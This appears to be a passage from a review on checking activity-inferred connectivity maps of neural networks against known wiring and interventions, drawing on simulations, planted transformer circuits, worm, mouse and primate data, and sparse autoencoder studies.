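Someone studying a language model can record activations on as much text as they like, so short scans aren't a problem. The last two rows are more concerning, because attention heads change the strength of connections between tokens from one text to the next, and all of a language model's activations come from the same input text. But a similar simulation with constant connection strengths scored only 0.70, so the changing strengths explain only part of the low score in the last row.

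### The same methods on other simulated systems

Sun and colleagues also simulated four other kinds of system: objects joined by springs, oscillators that tend to synchronize, genes that regulate one another, and simplified neurons. They tested two simple statistical scores on each, partial correlation and mutual information. Mutual information can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. The table shows the results for networks of 100 units in which each possible connection had a 4% chance of existing, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.04.

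| System | Mutual information, AUROC | Mutual information, AUPRC | Partial correlation, AUROC | Partial correlation, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Oscillators | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Genes | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Neurons | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

The researchers drew all four networks from the same family of random graphs. The systems differ mainly in how connected units affect one another and in the length and number of the recordings. These differences were enough to change mutual information's score from excellent to useless, and testing it only on genes would not have revealed that it fails on neurons. Partial correlation, which did so well on the simulated brain scans, scored poorly on all four systems.

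The new method did far better, with an AUPRC of 1.00 in all four cases, but it could fail when the recordings were noisy or incomplete. On the neurons, it failed at every noise level the researchers tested, even when the noise had a thousandth of the signal's power, and so did the two competing methods in that test. On the springs, it still recovered the connections perfectly when the researchers hid 30% of the objects, but its AUPRC fell to 0.05 when they recorded the objects' positions without their velocities. Hiding a random 10% of the neurons gave AUPRCs of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.05, depending on which neurons were missing.

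These experiments also show that a map can come out the same every time and still be wrong. Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis from three random starting points and compared the strongest 4% of connections. With the heaviest penalty on connection strength, the lists for the springs had an average overlap of 0.93, where 1 means identical, but the average AUPRC was only 0.25. A penalty a hundredth as large gave an overlap of 0.97 and an AUPRC of 1.00. Choosing the penalty with the most stable connections worked well in all five cases where they tried it, but a researcher who looked only at the heaviest penalty would have had no sign that the stable map was mostly wrong.

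### Transformers with circuits planted in them

For language models, a closer test than a simulated brain is a transformer whose circuit someone has planted deliberately.

Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a tool that produces transformers whose connections are known. The researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform. Tracr then calculates weights that carry out the program, with no training. It gives each variable its own entries in the residual stream. An instruction that combines information from several positions becomes an attention head, and an instruction that works on one position becomes part of an MLP.

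One example is a program that computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP writes 1 to the residual stream if the current token is an x and 0 otherwise. An attention head in the next layer then averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one. The planted circuit has one connection that matters, from the MLP's output to the head.

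A correlation map could easily miss it. Suppose that each token is an x with the same probability, independently of the others. At position t, the head's output is an average of t numbers, and the current token supplies only one of them. If s is the standard deviation of the MLP's output, the covariance of the two units is s²/t, and the standard deviation of the head's output is s/√t. Their correlation at the same token is therefore

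r = (s²/t) / (s × s/√t) = 1/√t

This is 1 at the first token, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.1 at the hundredth. Over all positions in 100-token texts, it is about 0.23. A map with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the only connection in the circuit, although setting the MLP's output to zero would also make the head's output zero on every text.

The same map would also contain strong false connections. Tracr stores a token's identity in the residual stream using one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the entry for the current token and 0 in the rest. Each pair of entries correlates at −0.5 if there are three equally common tokens, and at −1 if there are two. None of these entries affects another, but a researcher who used absolute correlations would rank these pairs above the real connection.

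Compiled transformers are unusually tidy, since most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own place. Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic in *InterpBench*, a collection of transformers trained to follow a planted circuit. During training, the researchers run the model on two texts and copy a component's activation from one run into the other. They make the same swap in the program the model is meant to follow, and train the model to match the program's output. A further training objective discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output. The weights come from ordinary training, so they look more like those of a normal model, but the researchers still know which components form the circuit.

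The InterpBench paper tests methods that find circuits by intervening on connections or by using gradients to estimate an intervention's effect. Neither it nor the Tracr paper tests maps inferred from correlations. Researchers do not appear to have run the methods described earlier, such as thresholded correlation, Ising couplings or independent component analysis, on either set of models and scored the resulting maps. This is surprising because the models are small, public and take little compute to run.

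Such a test may favor methods that use interventions, because InterpBench models, unlike ordinary ones, are trained to respond correctly when someone swaps their activations. A poor score for correlation would still be informative, because the method would have done poorly despite having unlimited text and a complete record of every activation.

### Shapes planted in a sparse autoencoder's input

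Bhalla and colleagues tested an activation-based method on planted structure, but they planted groups of features rather than connections. They asked whether Ising couplings can identify the features that together represent one continuous concept.

They made six versions each of eight kinds of geometric shape, including circles, spheres and spirals, and placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in a space of 128 dimensions. To make each artificial activation, they chose four shapes at random, picked a point on each, summed the four points, and added a tiny amount of noise. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 features on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once.

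To recover the groups, they fitted Ising couplings and ran a community-finding algorithm on the couplings' absolute values. The communities matched the shapes most clearly when about 8 to 16 features could be active at once. When fewer could be active, features served several shapes, and the groups were hard to tell apart. Allowing more gave each shape many features, and its group split into pieces.

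That range fits how the data were built. A circle takes up two dimensions, a sphere three, and so on, so four random shapes take up about 10.5 on average. But nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model, because nobody knows how many concepts a typical token involves or how many dimensions each concept takes up. The benchmark therefore shows that the choice matters, but researchers can't use it to make that choice for a language model.

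The results are pictures of the coupling matrix, with no adjusted Rand index or similar score, so it is hard to judge how good the recovery was or to compare it with other methods.

The benchmark also does not test the hardest part of the problem, which is distinguishing features that share a concept from features whose concepts merely appear together. Because the researchers chose the four shapes at random, no pair of shapes appeared together more often than any other. Each pair appeared together slightly less often than if the choices had been independent. A method that could not make this distinction would score no worse on this test.

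The shapes were not very crowded either. Together they need about 126 of the 128 available dimensions, although they still overlap because their orientations are random. A language model has to fit far more concepts into each dimension. It would be easy to make the benchmark harder by choosing some pairs of shapes together most of the time and by adding several hundred more shapes. If the couplings still recovered the right groups, the groups they recover in language models would be more believable.

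### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely and that powered early home computers and game consoles. The simulation covers about 3,500 transistors and every wire between them. Jonas and Kording recorded all the transistors while the chip started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

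Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the transistors as a whole were far from independent. Neuroscientists had reported the same combination in recordings from living neurons. The resemblance didn't help to identify any part of the chip or explain what the chip does. A method for finding shared patterns of activity, similar in purpose to independent component analysis, picked out signals related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory. Those patterns are real, but only someone who already knew how the chip worked could recognise them.

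The researchers also disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Some of these lesions stopped all three games, some stopped only one, and others had no effect. Each transistor helps with a basic operation, such as adding two binary digits or storing one, and the games differ in which operations they use while starting up. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the lesions that the chip contains transistors for Donkey Kong. With three other programs, the same transistors might have seemed specialised for something else.

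Engineers find it useful to describe the chip in terms of its registers that hold numbers, circuits that do arithmetic on them, and control logic that selects the next instruction. Neither the correlations nor the lesions revealed this organisation, even though the recordings were complete and had no noise.

The chip is the closest parallel to an artificial neural network among the systems considered here, since both are deterministic and researchers can record and change every part of them. The study suggests that better recordings alone will not turn a map of activity into an explanation. But it doesn't show how many lines on a correlation map would be false, because Jonas and Kording judged their results mainly by whether they led to an understanding of the chip. A chip also differs from a trained network in important ways. Its transistors are switches, a central clock drives them, and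 engineers designed it in a way that lets one small fault stop everything.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

Biologists can directly compare three kinds of map in the roundworm *C. elegans*, because they know its wiring, can record many of its neurons at once, and can activate single neurons with light.

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to tell which way a worm was crawling, then compared the graph it had inferred during training with the worm's real wiring. They report in a supplement that they found no similarities.

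Several limitations weaken the comparison. The inferred graph covered at most 15 of the worm's 302 neurons, because the researchers could identify only those 15 in every worm of the main study. Wang and colleagues point out that two of these neurons could appear connected because an unrecorded neuron sent input to both. They also say that they did not rigorously cross-validate their supplementary experiments, and they give no score for the comparison.

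The task may not have required a realistic graph. The model performed about as well with three neurons as with 15, and three neurons have only three pairs. Many different graphs could probably have supported the same predictions, so training did little to favor the true one.

Randi and colleagues (2023) directly measured effective connectivity, the influence of one neuron on another, in a living animal in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the other neurons in the worm's head responded, covering 23,433 pairs.

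The signals did not spread as models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons can release chemical messengers that drift to other neurons without passing through a synapse. Randi and colleagues tested worms with a mutation that interferes with this kind of release, and some of the responses disappeared. Some pairs of neurons therefore influence each other without being wired together. The atlas also predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did.

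The worm's wiring diagram is an incomplete reference for testing a map inferred from activity. If the map shows a connection where the diagram has none, the connection may be a mistake, or it may reflect a signal that the diagram leaves out, such as a chemical that drifts between neurons. Artificial networks have no equivalent of these chemicals. Every influence between two units passes through operations that the researcher can read from the code and the weights, so the reference is complete.

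### Neurons with similar responses in mouse cortex

Researchers have asked whether mouse neurons that respond alike are more likely to be connected. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then traced the wiring of the same tissue using electron microscopy.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) compared neurons' responses with their synaptic connections. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, both within and between layers and visual areas. Nearby neurons might be connected just because their branches often meet, so the study also compared connected pairs with pairs whose branches came close without forming a synapse. The connected pairs still had more similar responses.

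The researchers used a model of the recorded neurons to separate what each neuron responds to, such as a particular pattern, from where in the visual field it responds. After they accounted for how close the neurons' branches came to each other, only similarity in what the neurons responded to helped predict a connection. Neurons receiving input from the same cell also resembled one another more than the pairwise rule alone would predict.

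These findings are good evidence that activity carries information about wiring, but a tendency across many pairs is not enough to draw a reliable map. Suppose 3% of pairs with similar responses are connected, compared with 1% of other pairs. Similar pairs are then three times as likely to be connected, but if a map joined every similar pair, 97% of the connections it showed would not exist.

Ding and colleagues found the same tendencies in artificial recurrent networks they had trained on a simple classification task. Removing connections between units with similar responses also harmed these networks more than removing random connections did. Similar tests on transformers would be worthwhile. They could use pairs of units in different layers, with unconnected or weakly connected pairs from the same two layers as controls.

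### Tracers, stimulation and resting activity in primates

In monkeys, researchers establish the reference wiring by injecting a substance called a tracer into one area of the brain. Nerve fibres that end there carry the tracer back to their cell bodies, and counting the labelled cells shows how strongly other areas project to the injected one. *The nonhuman primate neuroimaging and neuroanatomy project* (Hayashi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of 31 injections with correlations between fMRI signals in 30 macaques.

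Agreement depended heavily on the area. The strength of the traced connections correlated with the fMRI map at 0.56 for an injection in area 7b but at 0.06 for one in area 9/46v, so an average over the whole brain would be a poor guide to either.

In a preliminary analysis, partial correlation matched the tracers slightly less well than ordinary correlation did (0.39 against 0.42), even though it should do better because it removes many indirect connections. Hayashi and colleagues note that they had not yet found the best way to regularise it, but the method's success on simulated scans did not produce an obvious advantage on real ones.

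Researchers can't inject tracers into living people to map their brain wiring, so they rely on diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. Rosen and Halgren (2021), in *A Whole-Cortex Probabilistic Diffusion Tractography Connectome*, used it to estimate the connections between 360 brain areas in 1,065 people. They compared this map with correlations between fMRI signals while people rested, and with the responses recorded in some areas after electrical stimulation of others. The diffusion MRI map was more similar to the stimulation responses than to the resting correlations.

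The wiring map in this comparison is itself an estimate from diffusion MRI, which produces many false connections. Hayashi and colleagues checked diffusion MRI against tracer data in macaques. At a very low threshold, it detected at least 99% of the real connections but correctly rejected less than 1% of the absent ones. Its estimates of connection strength were somewhat informative, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the tracer counts among the real connections.

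The human result fits the worm result fairly well. In the worm, activity at rest was closer to the measured influences than to the wiring, and in people, the estimated wiring was closer to the measured influences than to activity at rest. In both cases, the influences measured by stimulation seem to lie between wiring and correlation, as one would expect if signals mostly follow the wiring but can take several steps, while correlations also include the effects of common sources. This suggests that a correlation map of an artificial network should agree better with total effects than with direct weights.

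### What limits transfer to a language model

Noise and unrecorded neurons probably account for much of the disagreement in living brains. Researchers who study artificial networks have neither problem, so a method that does badly on the worm or the macaque could do better on a transformer. The order of the layers also determines the direction of influence, which was the hardest thing to recover in the simulated scans.

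However, the lack of noise can make connections impossible to infer. In the opening example, units B and C each had a private input, which allowed partial correlation to work out the connections. Suppose instead that A feeds B with a weight of 1 and nothing else affects B, so that B always equals A. If C also equals A, it may get its input from A, B, or both. All three arrangements produce the same activations, so no amount of recording can distinguish them. Real neurons and most simulated ones have some random variation of their own. In a language model, all the variation comes from the text, so two units that respond to the text in nearly the same way are nearly impossible to separate. This may be why the simulation in which only one region received a strong outside input is a better guide to language models than the easier simulations.

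A researcher could give each unit private variation by adding a little random noise to it while the model runs. The recordings would then contain information about how units influence each other that ordinary activations lack. But the map would no longer be inferred from normal activity, and anyone willing to change the units can also measure the effects of those changes directly.

Methods developed for brains also tend to use time. The method of Sun and colleagues estimates how a system changes from one moment to the next, assuming that its connections stay the same. A transformer applies different weights at each layer and calculates each layer's activations for a given token only once. Treating layers as moments in time would break that assumption, so a good score on NetSim is weak evidence about how such a method would perform on a transformer.

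The planted circuits have a different weakness. In a Tracr model, a connection either exists or doesn't, so false connections in a map are easy to count. An ordinary language model has tiny connections almost everywhere, so nearly any map will have perfect precision if every non-zero connection counts as real. If only connections above a certain strength count, precision depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. The researcher therefore has to define a correct connection in the larger model before assuming that a precision of 80% on a planted circuit applies there.

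One way to narrow the gap is to plant a few connections in the language model under study. The researcher could add units to several layers, choose their weights, and check whether the method finds the planted connections among thousands of ordinary units. The added units would process the same texts as the rest of the model and share its crowded residual stream. For the test to be fair, they would also need to be about as active as the model's own units and about as strongly correlated with other units, since a method may easily find an unusually strong or isolated connection and still miss most of the ones that training produced.

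## What a disagreement between two maps means

An inferred map and an independent measurement can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. The table lists four possible explanations, with an observation that would support each.

| Explanation | Supporting observation |
|---|---|
| The inferred map is wrong | The disputed lines disappear on new texts, or the same method gives similar false lines on a network with known connections |
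| The independent measurement is wrong or too weak | A larger or more sensitive version of it agrees with the map |
| The two use different units or inputs | The disagreement disappears when both use the same units and texts |
| Both are right about different properties | The disagreement remains with matched units and texts, and both results hold up on new data |

An independent measurement can miss a real connection. Suppose ablating one unit lowers another's activation by 0.3 on average, but the change varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1. A test on 25 texts would find a statistically significant effect only about a third of the time, while a test on 400 would almost always find one. Researchers who report no effect should therefore say how large an effect they could have detected.

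In brain research, the independent measurement is often incomplete. *Bringing Anatomical Information into Neuronal Network Models* (van Albada, Morales-Gregorio and colleagues, 2020) explains that anatomical data tend to cover only a fraction of what a brain network model needs. Modellers estimate the rest from statistical relationships, so a functional map may disagree with an estimate rather than with a measured connection. In an artificial network, all the weights are known, so a disagreement is more likely to come from an insensitive ablation.

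Two maps of the same computation can differ and both be exact if they use different units. If two units, x and y, each feed a separate later unit that copies it, a map of these four units has two lines. If the first layer is instead described by the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, the later units equal (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, so the map has four lines.

This happens in trained networks too. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that language models process syntax and meaning in separable subspaces, which are sets of directions that each combine many units. The same units take part in both, so a map of single units would not show the separation.

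Grouping units too coarsely can also hide effects. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) measures how far the effects of different pathways cancel in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The first measurement combined MLP neurons into coarse pathways. Separating 1,120 of the last layer's 8,960 neurons from the rest more than tripled the measured cancellation relative to a random baseline, from 0.03 to 0.11, because the coarse pathways had combined neurons with opposite effects. The inputs and interventions were the same in both measurements.

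### Grouping units by what drives them or by what they affect

Two accurate measurements can disagree even with the same units and inputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, showed this in small image classifiers by scoring the similarity of every pair of units in the same layer in four ways:

- **Covariance** measures how far the two units' activations vary together across images.
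- **Input sensitivity** measures whether the two units respond to small changes in the same pixels. For each image, the researchers calculated how much each pixel affects each unit, multiplied the two lists entry by entry, and added the results.
- **Output sensitivity** does the same with the units' effects on the network's ten outputs, one for each digit.
- **The loss Hessian** measures how much the effect of one unit on the network's error depends on the activation of the other. It is the second derivative ∂²L/∂h(i)∂h(j), where L is the error and h(i) and h(j) are the two activations.

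The researchers averaged each score over images and took its absolute value. Covariance and input sensitivity are "upstream" measures because they depend on what drives a unit. Output sensitivity and the loss Hessian are "downstream" measures because they depend on what the unit affects. They also made a normalised version of each measure so that a few highly variable or influential units don't dominate. For covariance, the normalised version is the absolute correlation.

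Upstream and downstream measures can group the same units differently. Suppose that x and y are independent inputs, units P and Q both copy x, and unit R copies y. One output adds P and R, and another copies Q. An upstream measure groups P with Q because they have the same activation on every input, even though they affect different outputs. A downstream measure groups P with R because they affect the same output, even though their activations are unrelated.

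Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings, which varied the amount of dropout or the strength of one of two penalties on large weights. They discarded 21 networks with under 80% accuracy, leaving 249. For these, they calculated all eight scores on images not used in training and grouped the units of each layer by modularity maximisation.

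Groupings were compared using a score from 0 to 1 that is high when one grouping largely predicts the other. Only groupings of the same layer in the same network were compared, so any disagreement had to come from the similarity measure or the clustering algorithm.

They had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. Instead, the groupings usually agreed well within each family of measures but little between the two families. Normalising the scores made little difference on average. The two underlying measures in each family differed moderately.

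These averages hide some variation. With weak weight penalties or little dropout, even the upstream measures agreed little with one another, and they agreed strongly only as these settings increased. Dropout made units behave like near-copies, which any measure of what drives a unit should group together, and this may explain part of the change. Setting one of the weight penalties high also produced moderate agreement between the two families, but only for unnormalised downstream scores.

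As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement between downstream measures was already present in these networks, but the agreement between upstream measures appeared only with training. The gap between the families was also present before training, and training narrowed it slightly. Such a gap is expected by default, since nothing in a random network would route similar signals to the same outputs, so it isn't evidence that training produced separate input and output modules.

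The study covers only small networks on a simple task, and it reports the agreement in charts rather than numbers. Still, it shows that a correlation map and a map of effects on the output can differ even when both are accurate.

### Input and output roles in transformers

Researchers do not appear to have repeated this comparison of groupings on a transformer. The closest evidence concerns single sparse autoencoder features.

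In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they used the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most favours. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt promotes the highest-ranked token from the list.

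Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Another, in layer 22, promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81, but an input score of zero. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores.

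A feature can have an input score of zero and still be related to its input. For example, a feature that responds to "cat" and promotes "cute" would score zero, because its list contains neither "cat" nor "kitten".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared the two roles more directly. They used a language model to describe what activates each feature in Gemma 2 2B and what amplifying the feature promotes in the output, then tested the descriptions. Of the features with reliable descriptions at both ends, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. That figure includes shifts between related meanings, such as from cats to cuteness, so it doesn't show that most features connect unrelated ideas.

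Neither study grouped the features, so we can't tell from them whether a transformer's upstream and downstream communities differ. Even if features respond to some words and promote different ones, two features that share both sets of words could belong together in both maps. A direct test would group one layer's features once by correlation and once by their effects on the output, then compare the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index.

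### What an inferred map is for

Whether a disagreement counts against an inferred map depends on how we interpret the map. If we take it causally, as an estimate of wiring or influence, it is wrong when it conflicts with the weights or the results of interventions. If we take it as a description of which units are active together, we should judge it by its predictions.

The practical case for the causal view is strong because people often use maps to decide which units to remove or change. Deng and colleagues found that for most pairs of a concept and a relation, only a few groups of co-active features had a significant effect on the model's output, so it would usually be wrong to treat every group as an important part of the computation. The causal view also provides a clear test that a map can fail.

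One objection is that wiring and influence are themselves imperfect standards. A weight may never matter, and the size of an ablation's effect depends on whether later units are free to respond. Lange and colleagues argue that structural modules are useful only to the extent that they support distinct functions, and cite evidence that modules with very sparse connections between them don't always have separate functions. This is a good reason not to treat weights as decisive evidence about function. But if a map shows one unit influencing another and no reasonable intervention finds that influence, that still counts against the map.

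An advantage of the descriptive view is that coordinated activity is a real property of a network that the weights don't readily show. For example, Zheng and colleagues' maps could predict how well a model would handle a text, and those predictions would be just as accurate if an ablation found no influence between the units.

This view can make a map impossible to refute. When Wang and colleagues found no similarity between their inferred worm graph and the worm's wiring, they suggested that the graph showed functional rather than structural connections, and that its lines might reflect correlations with unrecorded neurons. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could explain almost any mismatch.

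A descriptive map can still fail a test if the researcher specifies in advance what it should predict and which baseline it must beat. In the worm study, the inferred graph identified the direction of crawling 95.5% of the time on worms from a separate study, compared with 88.9% for a model with no graph. The margins of error overlap, so the benefit of the graph is uncertain. When the researchers forced the graph's connections towards all-or-nothing values, the model no longer generalised well to new worms. The useful information therefore seems to lie in graded combinations of activity rather than in a list of separate connections.

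*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes another test that a descriptive claim could have failed. The researchers found that tasks from the same cognitive domain tended to engage overlapping sets of neurons. To check whether this only reflected similar prompts, they measured prompt similarity for 46 tasks in four ways. The effect of domain remained after they controlled for each measure, which makes a simple explanation based on prompt meaning less likely, although the prompts may share properties that the four measures missed.

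The descriptive view is better for most correlation maps, provided that researchers keep to it. Calling a group of units a "circuit", or saying that one unit "drives" another, is a causal claim and needs causal evidence. Researchers should also choose the standard before comparing the maps. Otherwise, they can count agreement with the weights as support for the map and dismiss disagreement as irrelevant.

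### Whether there is one true map

Both views assume that there are definite facts for a map to get right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the related assumption that a network's behaviour has only one correct mechanistic explanation. They used networks small enough to search through the possible explanations.

One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including

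(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. Explaining the network requires identifying which steps it uses and which units carry them out.

The researchers tried two common strategies. In one, they looked for circuits that gave the right answer when run without the rest of the network, then tried to interpret each unit in the circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

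In the other, they started with a formula and looked for units whose activations matched its intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the network's output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each formula.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches to formulas from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions.

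Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a unit that doesn't affect the answer. The counts may also miss some explanations, because the search for circuit interpretations left out gates spread across several neurons, and the researchers skipped the largest circuits in most of their experiments. In any case, the XOR network passed the tests for two different formulas, so the problem isn't only how explanations are counted.

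Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses:

- **Accept more than one explanation.** An explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Defenders of one interpretability method gave a similar answer to critics who argued that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways.
- **Prefer the simplest explanation.** In these experiments, simplicity did not single out one. It is also unclear why one additional unit should rule out an otherwise good explanation.
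- **Use stricter tests.** Researchers could require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter, or to pass several different kinds of test.
- **Accept that the evidence may never settle the question.** Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

The researchers acknowledge that large language models differ greatly from their small networks and may not have the same problem. But they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should explain why.

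The results are less troubling for connectivity maps than for complete explanations. In the XOR network, anyone can read every weight and measure the effect of changing every unit. Once a researcher has fixed the units, inputs and type of intervention, there is only one correct table of effects. Uncertainty arises when someone selects a small part of that table and gives its units a meaning. A researcher can therefore settle by experiment whether one unit affects another, as an inferred map may indicate, but when two people extract different circuits from the same network, there may be no fact about which circuit is right.

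### Diagnosing one disputed connection

Suppose that features F and G correlate at 0.9, their weight product is negligible, and ablating either one doesn't change the other. G is in a later layer than F, so it could not have affected F at the same token anyway. But this doesn't explain why G correlates with F even though ablating F leaves G unchanged.

The researcher should first check that the ablation was a fair test. F has to be active on the texts used, and the ablation has to cover earlier tokens if F could reach G through an attention head. The researcher should then compare the fall in G with the expected effect. If F fully accounted for the correlation and the relationship were linear, lowering F by three standard deviations would lower G by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 standard deviations. A fall of less than 0.05 standard deviations is under 2% of that.

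Three explanations remain. Let S be something that comes before both features, such as a word in the text or an earlier unit.

**Shared input:** F = S and G = S.

**An unrecorded intermediate unit:** F = S, M = F and G = M, where M is missing from the map.

In the compensation case, F = S, M = F and G = M + B, where B = max(0, S − F) is a backup that becomes active when F falls below S.

In ordinary use, F and G both equal S in all three cases, so their activations alone can't distinguish the cases. Small private inputs would reduce the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The table shows what happens to G under three interventions when S starts at 1.

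| Explanation | G after ablating F | G after ablating F and holding any backup at its stored activation | G after removing S and holding F at its stored activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrecorded intermediate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compensation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

**To test for an unrecorded unit M between F and G**, the researcher should check what the original ablation held fixed. If M passes F's effect on to G, ablating F should change G, so a true absence of response rules M out unless something compensates. But if the ablation measured only F's direct effect on G, it held M at its stored activation, and G could not respond through M. In that case, the researcher should repeat the ablation with all later units free to change.

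If G now falls, the researcher can look for M by ablating F again while holding the whole output of one MLP or attention layer at its stored value, and repeating this for each layer between F and G. If holding a layer prevents G from falling, the path runs through that layer. This works even if M isn't a feature on the map, because the researcher holds the layer's original output rather than an autoencoder's approximation of it.

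To test for shared input, the researcher can remove S while keeping F at its stored activation. If G's activation falls, G was receiving the signal from S by a route that bypasses F. If it stays the same, F was enough to sustain it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserted the tokens that most strongly activate a feature into unrelated texts to test whether those tokens alone could activate it. This test can help find S, since tokens that activate both F and G are a good candidate for it. The researcher can then remove those tokens while holding F at the activation it had when they were present.

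The researcher can test for compensation with either of the earlier checks, by ablating F while holding the suspected backup units at their stored activations or by ablating those units together with F. If the units were compensating, G's activation should fall in both cases. Holding every unit between F and G fixed would not work, because that would include M and hide F's effect on G.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured joint effects of this kind by removing different combinations of features. For all 18 pairings of model and behaviour, the ranking of new combinations improved when it took interactions between pairs of features into account, so single ablations do miss joint effects in practice. But a joint effect doesn't prove compensation, where the backup becomes more active when F is removed. Two units that are always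 active can also do the same job, and so produce a joint effect.

Shared input is the most likely explanation of the original observations. An intermediate unit would normally make G respond. Compensation requires a backup that receives the same information as F and closely replaces F's effect. It also involves a shared source, because S feeds both F and the backup.

The result determines what to do with the line. If F and G only share an input, the line belongs on a descriptive map but not on a causal one. If B compensates for F, a map of how the model normally works should include the path through M, even though pruning F would not change G. Xu makes a similar distinction for groups of attention heads, which may be active together because they perform a function, share a source, or add a similar signal that the rest of the network cancels.

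### When agreement misleads

Agreement between two maps can be as hard to interpret as disagreement, because the measurements may share a bias. Lange and colleagues' untrained networks are a good example. Let u(k) and v(k) be the effects of two units on output k, and let p(k) be the probability that the network gives to digit k. For one image, the output sensitivity is

Σ u(k) v(k)

and, if the network uses the standard error measure for classifiers, the loss Hessian is

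Σ p(k) u(k) v(k) − (Σ p(k) u(k)) × (Σ p(k) v(k))

An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. The Hessian is then about a tenth of what the output sensitivity would be if each unit's average effect were subtracted. Because the formulas are so similar, two downstream groupings can agree before the network has learned anything.

Agreement between the upstream measures is more informative. For units that only add up weighted inputs, input sensitivity is WWᵀ and covariance is WΣWᵀ, where W holds the weights and Σ is the covariance of the inputs. Nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so the two can differ substantially. This fits the finding that the upstream measures began to agree only with training.

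Activation size is another common source of false agreement. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares how often sparse autoencoder features fire with whether they influence the model. In three of the four autoencoder designs, features that fired more often were less likely to be influential, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In the fourth, TopK, the correlation was +0.74. The paper attributes this exception to the design, which links how often a feature fires to its average activation. The method used to estimate influence was also sensitive to activation size, so the two measurements could agree for a reason that had little to do with the features' roles.

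A map based on covariance can agree with ablations for the same reason. Units with large activations tend to have large covariances and also large effects when set to zero. The covariance of two units is the product of both activation sizes and their correlation, while the effect of an ablation is the product of the first unit's activation size and a weight. If activation sizes, correlations and weights were unrelated, and their logarithms had equal variance, the logarithms of the covariance and the effect would still correlate at 1/√6 (about 0.41). Using correlations instead of covariances, and dividing each effect by the size of the change that caused it, would remove this false agreement.

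Incomplete brain data can create the same problem. If modellers fill gaps in a wiring diagram by assuming that nearby areas are more strongly connected, and nearby areas also tend to be active together, a functional map will match the filled-in connections whether or not they exist. Van Albada and colleagues recommend validating such estimates, for instance by leaving out some measured connections and checking how well the method predicts them. A functional map should be tested the same way, with separate scores for measured and estimated connections.
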